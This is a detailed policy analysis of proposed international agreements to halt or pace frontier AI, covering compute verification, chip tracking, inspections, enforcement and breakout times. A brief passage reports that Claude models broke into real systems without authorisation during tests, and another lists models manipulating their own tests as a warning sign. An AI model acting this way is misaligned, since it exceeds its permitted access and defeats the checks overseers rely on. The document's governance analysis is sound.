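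| Joint international project | Competing national projects | National control and commercial competition | The project loses control of its own AI |

More than 300 prominent people, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The signatories want governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples of possible prohibitions without endorsing any particular one. These include bans on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, deploying AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and developing AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it.

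Another of its examples would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could comply by authorising its models to design their successors, which is the feedback loop that worries proponents of a halt. Removing those four words would close the loophole, but inspectors would then need to know whether a model could copy or significantly improve itself. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

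Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. Five weeks before it, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The testing that such prohibitions would need has some support. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory tests of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body.

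The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. The statement is too short to specify what counts as a step towards superintelligence, or how to measure scientific consensus and public support. A developer could therefore train ever larger models and claim that none was meant to be superintelligent.

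The MIRI draft would give the public less power than the statement's signatories want, because the American and Chinese governments could end the halt by amending the agreement without asking anyone else.

Wagman would let development continue until an agreed warning sign appeared. Her suggested signs include a rapid rise in AI's share of AI research, models that manipulate their own tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in computing, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. Specified kinds of development would then slow or pause before the dangerous ability arrived. She considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

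It is easier to sign, but it depends on measurements that evaluators can barely make today, as METR found at Anthropic in October. Rival governments would probably interpret ambiguous evidence to suit themselves. Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting makes any later halt harder, because once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another.

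Shortly before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called for talks on jointly slowing the pace of AI development. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five first steps: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. None of these would slow development by itself. The governments have since agreed to set up a channel. The think tank also noted that the AI workers' open letter in favour of pacing did not define the mechanisms.

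On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The think tank's optimistic reading was that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. It also cited a post in which China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between genuine threats and ordinary technological competition, and for Washington to prove first that any rules would bind American companies. A numerical limit on training would satisfy both requests better than a promise to go slowly.

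Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes capping the electrical power of new data centres, which would be a simple way to set a numerical limit on the pace of AI development. Inspectors can see data centres and estimate their power use, so this limit would be easier to check than most. But if new chips did twice as much calculation per watt, developers could add twice as much computing capacity without exceeding the cap. The cap also would not affect existing data centres.

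The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan for an international slowdown, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic US rules might come first. The group expects these rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. That would help during negotiations, though the rules might also reduce Beijing's incentive to sign if Chinese developers were catching up anyway.

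In a joint international project, the United States, China and perhaps others would build advanced AI together in shared facilities and forbid it elsewhere. No member would have to fear that a rival would build it first, and scientists could stop without giving anyone the lead. However, a member could leave with what its scientists had learned, and whoever controlled the project would hold enormous power. Scher and colleagues reject such a project for now because an international body would know no better than a company how to align a superintelligence. They would consider a monitored project later, as part of lifting the halt.

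The choice between a halt and a slower pace depends a good deal on what alignment research needs. Amodei believes researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and some developers hope slightly better models will do much of the research themselves. If so, a slower pace might be enough. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, since the first models able to do the research might be neither aligned nor controllable, and might not solve the problem quickly even if they were. They think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

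### Better algorithms and more computation at run time

An agreement that capped only compute would gradually stop working, because better algorithms would make smaller runs more capable. The MIRI draft's main defences against this are the research ban and the whitelist. The technical body would also test permitted models so it could lower the thresholds if their abilities grew.

These measures suit gradual progress better than a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold. After another jump of that size, a capability that would have taken 16 H100s five years would take them about eight months. By the drafters' calculation, the time would fall from two years to about 100 days. Lowering the legal compute limit would not solve this, because a secret developer using unmonitored chips would already be breaking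 the law. The governments would have to find much smaller clusters or prevent the discovery. An entirely different approach to AI that needed few chips would make the compute limits ineffective, which is why the research ban can extend beyond today's methods.

Developers could also improve small models by training them on material written by existing frontier models. Inspectors could refuse this for runs above 10²² FLOP, because the whitelist covers methods of generating data, but smaller runs would need no approval.

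Developers can also improve results without further training by letting a finished model reason for longer, try many answers and check them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for the model in the worked example to generate about seven trillion tokens. The draft would forbid using that model for prohibited research but would not cap the computation spent on running it. The technical body would watch for better ways of using old models.

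In August 2025 this gap seemed acceptable, because existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption looks weaker now, because METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's models are still below the early-warning threshold for automated research. A halt that left such models in use would also need rules about what people could use them for. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules would have to be more invasive than controls on training, and might become impossible to enforce if models advanced far enough first.

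### Lost benefits and the charge of censorship

The limits would affect some AI that has little to do with superintelligence. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale. Under the MIRI draft, it would have needed an exemption. The technical body could grant exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other uses it judged safe, unless the American or Chinese government objected. These exemptions could cover training runs above the ceiling. The body could also presume approval for smaller runs of the same kind.

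Exemptions would allow many specialised tools, but not those that depend on a better general model. For example, a system that reads thousands of papers, proposes an experiment and finds flaws in it needs broad reasoning, which would also help it do AI research. The ban on more efficient chips would keep data centres using more electricity than necessary. Scher and colleagues want this ban because a secret data centre that used less power would be easier to hide.

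The research rules are the most contentious part. Many scientists would call it censorship if a government could stop them from publishing or teaching a mathematical method. For example, a hospital researcher working on tumour detection might find a way to train a scan-reading model with a tenth of the usual computation. If the method also worked for language models, she might have to report it to a government agency and keep it secret.

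Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it unavoidable here because AI capabilities grow through both computing power and better algorithms. If only one were limited, AI could still advance through the other. They want the rules to be as narrow as possible, and point out that the United States has restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company.

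In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated the constitutional right to free speech, so the precedent is shaky. Scher and colleagues also cite American export controls on encryption, which treated it as a weapon until 1996. That example arguably supports their critics, because encryption now protects everyday online banking and shopping.

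Critics fear that powers to restrict research would help authoritarian governments. Supporters of the restrictions reply that limits on a few fields would be less dangerous than a company building a superintelligence that obeyed it, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. This argument will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near, because they would see a certain loss of freedom now in exchange for protection from something that might never happen. Independent courts and a public list of forbidden topics would reduce that loss, although a list detailed enough to be fair might also help a secret project decide what to research.

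## Checking compliance through chips, data centres and inspections

A government that accepted limits on training would want evidence that its rivals were keeping to them. Chips are the best place to look, because they need factories, buildings and electricity, while data and algorithms fit on a small disk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

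- Owners did the computing they say they did.
- That computing followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale computing.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large number of scattered chips.

A violator has to evade only one of these checks and would choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator would build one, and the whole system would have only about a 30% chance of catching the violation.

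No government can confirm all four claims today. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable now but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the total. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report them to their own government. Officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. A company that bought 2,000 chips but declared 1,500 would have to account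 for the other 500.

Foreign inspectors would see less. They would spot-check the sales records, interview some technicians and use satellite images and electricity data as independent evidence. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines that supply so much power. But sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an office building.

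Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters first:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time the cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For most of these sizes, inspectors would register a cluster before its owner could finish a forbidden training run, but the timetable works less well for sizes in between. For example, a cluster of 5,000 H100s could finish a run in 2.3 days, but inspectors might not register it until day 10. The timetable also gives the smallest clusters two years, which conflicts with the 120 days in the draft's main text.

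Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A violator could therefore spread chips over many small sites, or hide them in a building that already uses a lot of power. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter and desalination plant to check for chips hidden in the second way.

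Smuggled chips are harder to find because sales records name the wrong buyer. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China, a range that includes Epoch AI's later median estimate. They suggest paying owners to hand in chips or move them to monitored sites, and buying broken ones so that nobody can secretly repair them. An amnesty would probably help too, because without one, a company that declared smuggled chips would be giving American prosecutors evidence against it.

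### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. An AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on logic chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three TSMC plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

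Inspectors would record what enters and leaves each plant, from memory factories to server assembly plants, and check that the numbers agree. An H100, for example, uses five stacks of memory. If a packaging plant received 1 million stacks and reported 180,000 finished H100s, it should have 100,000 stacks left in storage or scrap. If inspectors could not find them, somebody might have used them to make another 20,000 chips. A plant could also hide working chips by reporting them as defective, so the MIRI draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

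After that, owners would have to give the agreement's technical body 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using identification numbers that are hard to fake. If a missing chip always comes to light when an inspector asks to see it, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)ⁿ

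where *n* is the number of chips checked. If 1% of a million chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of discovering it. If 1,000 chips are missing, 300 checks give only a 26% chance, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. But even 3,000 checks would have only a 5% chance of revealing that 17 chips were missing, although 17 H100s would exceed the MIRI draft's cluster limit. Sampling can therefore uncover large diversions but not small ones.

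Inspectors would learn less from the supply chain about China's own chips. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without EUV machines, so tracking those machines would not reveal its output. Tracking high-bandwidth memory would work better while China depends on foreign supplies. Eventually American inspectors would have to count chips inside Chinese factories, and Chinese inspectors would want the same access to TSMC. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, but too many to ignore. At the speed assumed in the registration timetable, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

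Chips can also disappear after a legitimate sale. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and were thought to contain Nvidia chips. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that another group had sent Nvidia servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and set up dummy machines to fool inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the machines are real and working, rather than just count boxes in a warehouse. They would have more help than American export officials do now, because the agreement would also oblige Beijing to find the chips.

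### Gathering chips in declared sites

Each government would give the technical body a register of its covered clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Large data centres could stay where they are, while most clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites. Inspectors might need to be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

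At the site, inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and install seals and cameras. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the building's design for hidden rooms, including during construction. These checks would show that the declared chips exist and have stayed in place. An owner could try to get around them by replacing working chips with broken ones, so inspectors would also need to test some of the chips.

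Chips have to be gathered in known places because current ones cannot reliably report where they are or what they are doing. Their owners could refuse the necessary software update, and a government could probably defeat it. Scher and colleagues expect sufficiently secure remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then fit it to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

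### Establishing what the chips compute

Inspectors can most easily confirm that a chip is switched off. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, which could make the early years of an agreement expensive.

Inspectors would first want to know whether running chips are being used for training or for inference, the use of a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference. Connecting chips with slow cables could therefore let a company run its existing models but prevent it from training new ones. The distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, because much of the computation goes into generating answers, as in inference.

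For a more detailed check, inspectors could repeat part of the training. Suppose a company says it spent a month training a small, permitted model. It keeps the code and training data, and saves copies of the model along the way. The inspectors choose a few of these copies at random, continue the training from each one on chips they trust, and check whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because chips do not always produce exactly the same results.

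A company might invent a training record that passes this test. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to make that harder, such as requiring the company to start from random weights and use its data in a random order. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. Even a perfect match would show only that the company did the work it declared, since the same chips could also have done other work.

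To rule that out, inspectors would use sensors that measure power use or temperature to estimate everything the chips did, then compare that estimate with the declared work. These estimates are imprecise, because a chip's useful output can vary from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak. If inspectors could account for 95% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would equal the output of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days. A company could also hide secret work by making its declared work look slower than it was.

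Devices called network taps could reveal secret work more directly by recording samples of the data passing between chips. However, the most thorough taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips, and they could not read encrypted data without the key.

Security features inside the chips would reveal the most. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, and inspectors could check the signature. Some AI chips already have related features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. China and the United States would also have reason to distrust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

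Both studies describe advantages of separate monitoring devices. These can use older and simpler chips, which the two sides could examine or even make together.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite images, electricity data, suppliers' records and tips from insiders can point to a hidden data centre. The next step is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Under the MIRI draft, the host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Executive Council changed the limit.

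Once inside, inspectors would easily recognise a large data centre from its server racks and cooling equipment, but they may not get permission to enter. China and the United States could each use their veto on the Executive Council to block an inspection at home. This seems a serious flaw, because a cheating government could hide the evidence. The parties could reduce the problem by treating a refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest for governments that do not cooperate.

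People working on a secret AI project may notice and report violations that satellites miss. Such projects need engineers, technicians and builders. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4. If each person on a team that size had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 76%. For a hand-picked team of 20, it would be about 10%. AI could shrink these teams by taking over more of the work.

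The MIRI draft would let whistleblowers report anonymously, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues add that employees should meet inspectors regularly in person and see some of their employer's declarations, so they can spot lies. Rewards might encourage more people to report, but governments could see this as paying people to betray their country. An engineer in China would take a great risk by trusting any of these promises.

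Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each keep investigating independently, and the technical body would give both governments everything it learned. But an intelligence agency may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source, and a third country would have trouble checking the claim.

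Researchers disagree about how far an agreement should rely on human sources for verification. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers of verification. They think each layer could in principle cover all four claims, but call the reliability of these layers unclear. Harack and colleagues consider human sources less suitable as the main means of verification. The second view seems safer for an agreement with China, where the state can watch the small group of people who know about a secret project.

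### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector who can examine a training run may also be able to steal the model. A company would worry about losing its weights and training methods, and a military about revealing what it uses AI for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal system would show one country that another is following the rules while protecting both countries' most important secrets.

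The simplest way to protect sensitive material is to keep it on site. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could review code and data at the training site but could not take away any data or storage devices. However, a clever training method may be short enough for them to memorise.

Harack and colleagues propose a way for computers to do the checking without showing people the secrets:

1. Monitored equipment in the company's data centre produces a short code, or cryptographic commitment, from the model, data and software in use. The code does not reveal them, but the company cannot later substitute different files without changing it.
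2. The company sends the real files in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured.
3. A computer there confirms that the files match the code and runs the inspectors' tests on them. The tests can stay secret too, so that the company cannot prepare for them.
4. The inspectors receive only the result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of such a site to make it trustworthy. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, while the company's side would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals.

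Short answers make theft much harder. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits, and a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Even a thousand answers a day for a year would reveal at most 365,000 bits, or about 46 kilobytes. That is far too little to copy the model but could be enough to describe a valuable training method, so the company would also need to limit which questions the tests can include.

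Parts of this system already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used chip security features for confidential safety tests. Such tests could do more than help enforce compute limits. The uses listed in a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, include confirming a model's capabilities and whether its developer tested it properly.

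Automatic tests may not resolve every suspicious case. A human expert could investigate further but might remember secrets. An AI auditor could do the same work and then have its memory erased. Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI would be good enough for this. Models have improved since, but both governments would have to trust the auditor. During tests, Claude models broke into real systems without authorisation.

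Military data centres are the hardest to check. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, although other countries might see this as unfair. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can examine the chips without seeing the rest. They expect that even after five years of work, governments would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons.

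### What works now and what needs years

The three main studies set out to detect violations of very different sizes:

| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available first | On-site inspectors, sales records, satellites and switching chips off | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Intelligence, satellite images and some existing chip security features |
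| Needs development | Secure remote monitoring | Reliable sensors, network taps and chip security | A neutral data centre and secure monitoring devices |
| Time | One day for the largest sites, two years for the smallest; two to five years to develop remote monitoring | Depends on research, pilot projects and attempts to break the system | Five years for rules on data-centre computing; perhaps several months for some external devices |
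| Cost | Monitoring equipment, new buildings and payments to chip owners | $120 billion if 4 million H100s needed replacing | Major investment |
| Smallest target | 16 H100-equivalents, though sites below 100 may be hard to find | Thousands of chips used for several months | Small data centres as well as large ones, unless governments exempt weaker chips |

At the speed assumed in the registration timetable, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months. This is roughly the smallest violation that Baker and colleagues set out to detect, but ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run. Their technical methods would therefore suit an agreement on frontier models better than MIRI's halt. To enforce the halt, governments would have to rely more on counting chips and on human sources.

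The $120 billion covers only replacing about 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than four times that many H100s, so the bill could now be much larger, although newer chips cost less for the same amount of computing. Adding external devices would avoid replacing chips, but precise measurements could require a device for every chip, or millions in total. Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues report that one of the leading approaches to hardware verification received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

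If governments began serious work in early 2027, the five-year estimate would take them to 2032, near the end of the range of median forecasts for automated AI research. They might therefore have to start with on-site inspectors and idle chips. All these plans need cooperation from governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI overview by Scher and Thiergart, assumes strong political support for that cooperation. Scher and Thiergart add that an agreement might be unnecessary if strict export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead.

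The technical estimates may also be out of date, because the studies appeared before Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking. Similar models could help engineers find weaknesses in verification equipment before installing it, but they could also help a government defeat equipment already in use.

### Why research is harder to verify than training

A researcher can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a few chips. Inspectors then have no large building to find and little electricity to measure, so verification depends mainly on people.

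Frontier AI research involves few enough people that monitoring them is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Inspectors could also check the code used in permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

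These checks could show that well-known researchers had apparently moved on to other work, but would be much less useful against a government that recruited unknown graduates or described its general AI work as medical research. Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence agencies might miss a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI, so inspectors could not interview everyone capable of contributing.

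Existing models might do some of the research too. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect the training of a new model much more easily than the use of an existing one to help design its successor. To detect that use, inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model to do. This would intrude on ordinary users and might still miss a research project divided into harmless-looking questions.

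### Distributed training and smaller models

Developers have become better at training one model across several sites. With no loss of speed, 63 groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, or 24 days at half the speed, even though no group exceeded the MIRI draft's cluster limit. The draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would still have to discover that the groups were working together.

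Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will work almost as well as training in one place, so they want verification to cover small data centres. Tracking individual chips would help, because developers would still have to obtain about 1,000 of them, unless they could use thousands of ordinary consumer devices instead. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers might still expose a project that used consumer devices, because it would probably involve many people.

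More efficient training would cause the same problem even without spreading the work. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to provide the same protection. With a sixfold annual fall, the limit would have to drop below three in the first year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

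Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent the spread of a particular capability forever. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against capabilities that later become cheap and widespread. The MIRI draft relies instead on its research ban to stop the efficiency improvements that would make those capabilities cheaper. Its chip limits would remain useful only as long as that ban held, and inspectors have fewer ways to check the ban than any other part of the agreement.

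## Enforcement, withdrawal and states that refuse

Evidence of a violation matters only if other governments act on it. Suppose Brazil has joined the MIRI agreement, and Japanese officials suspect it of hiding 10,000 H100s in an aluminium smelter. Under Article XI of the draft, Japan would notify Brazil, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation.

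If Japan was not satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. Within 24 hours of the council's decision, Brazil would have to open the smelter to inspectors both countries had accepted. The council could also have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions with experts. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend cyber or military action.

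Even if the council decided at once, inspectors might not get in until six days after Japan's first message. At the speed assumed in the registration timetable, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, five times the draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept that the five-day deadline may be too long. Article XI also doesn't require the accused government to switch off the suspected chips in the meantime. Such a rule would help, but it would also let a government shut down a rival's legal data centre just by making an accusation.

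### When the accused sits on the council

This procedure could work against Brazil because Brazil has no vote on the council. The United States and China could each veto the inspection, a finding that they had cheated, and a call for sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over a similar veto in 1946, when they discussed the Baruch Plan for controlling nuclear energy.

Under the earlier text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the larger council could order an inspection of any country, including a council member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. If the council had only two members, a similar rule would let each government inspect the other unless both objected. The United States and China might accept that for a limited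 number of inspections, but probably not for sanctions.

Enforcement between the two would therefore depend mostly on what each did by itself. The obvious response to cheating is to resume AI development. In the game described earlier, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% gets 3 if both sides keep the agreement and 3.72 if it cheats without being caught. If its rival catches it and both race, it gets 0.78. With a 30% chance of detection:

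value of cheating = (0.7 × 3.72) + (0.3 × 0.78) ≈ 2.84

This is slightly less than the 3 it gets by complying, so the threat to resume would deter it. With these made-up payoffs, the threat works whenever the chance of detection is above about 25%. The threat is also believable, because a government that had just caught its rival cheating would want to catch up anyway. But carrying it out would bring back the race, and the calculation assumes that the government discovers the cheating in time to respond.

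### Article XII and the use of force

Article XII would let any party act against a country or company if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to. The target would not have to be a party to the agreement. Except in emergencies, governments would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

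The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, and publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules.

An attacker would not need the council's approval in advance. The council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States could bomb a data centre and then veto a finding that the strike was unnecessary. The veto would protect a reckless attacker as well as a country that cheats. Countries outside the agreement would have made no promise about retaliation and could treat a strike as an act of war.

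The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to when "an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers reject using force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and a training run is far removed from an armed attack.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea built them and kept them despite UN sanctions. These cases suggest that force may be an option against weaker states, but not that anyone would bomb a data centre in China, Russia or the United States.

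### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft has no end date. A government could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to destroy its larger AI clusters and chipmaking equipment, or move them abroad under council-approved control. It would still be subject to Article XII after it left.

For the United States, this would mean giving up roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, based on end-of-2025 figures. A government that was leaving to build more powerful AI would be unlikely to do that. The clause would mainly serve as a warning that a country that left and kept its chips could expect sanctions or an attack. Some governments might refuse to join for that reason.

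*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the leading members and start building data centres. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members that had to wait a year before leaving could fall behind. MIRI's longer notice period protects the remaining members from the one that leaves. An agreement could address both risks by shortening the notice period if the technical body confirmed that an outsider was catching up.

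Governments can also dispute whether a withdrawal is valid. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, although North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

Hardware could make leaving more difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest three options, which they left out of their draft:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters.
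- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

These measures would work faster than sanctions and do less damage than bombs. However, a kill switch would let a rival shut down computers that hospitals and banks might depend on, and a determined government might be able to disable it.

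### How long a breakout might take

The table below gives rough estimates of breakout time based on the number of chips. It assumes that the stock of chips stays at its end-of-2025 level, except in the Colossus 2 row, which uses Epoch AI's 2026 figure. It also assumes that every chip achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed and that all of them can work on one training run without losing time. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so the table covers three possible amounts.

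| Chips used | H100-equivalents | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden site | 10,000 | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 24 days | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| All chips in China | 1.7 million | 17 days | 5.6 months | 4.7 years |
| All chips in the United States | 12 million | 2.4 days | 24 days | 8 months |

A real breakout would take longer, because engineers would have to reconnect the chips, run experiments and refine the model. If this work took six months, China would need about a year to complete a breakout that required 10²⁸ FLOP. Better algorithms could shorten the training run. A sixfold improvement, the central estimate for a single year of open research, would cut it from 5.6 months to 28 days. A better AI can also help build the next one. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with uranium, since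 having enriched some does not help a country enrich more.

The estimate suggests that declared chips are a greater breakout risk than hidden ones. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over its own data centres might complete a breakout within months, while sanctions often take years to have much effect. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and shutting down chip factories, which could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They decided against it because it would take away AI services people already use, and because they are optimistic that verification and a firm political response would be enough.

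The stock of chips would keep growing unless Washington and Beijing capped production. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which compute doubles every six months. The trailing country starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Two years into the pause, the extra chips have cut the catch-up time to 5.7 months.

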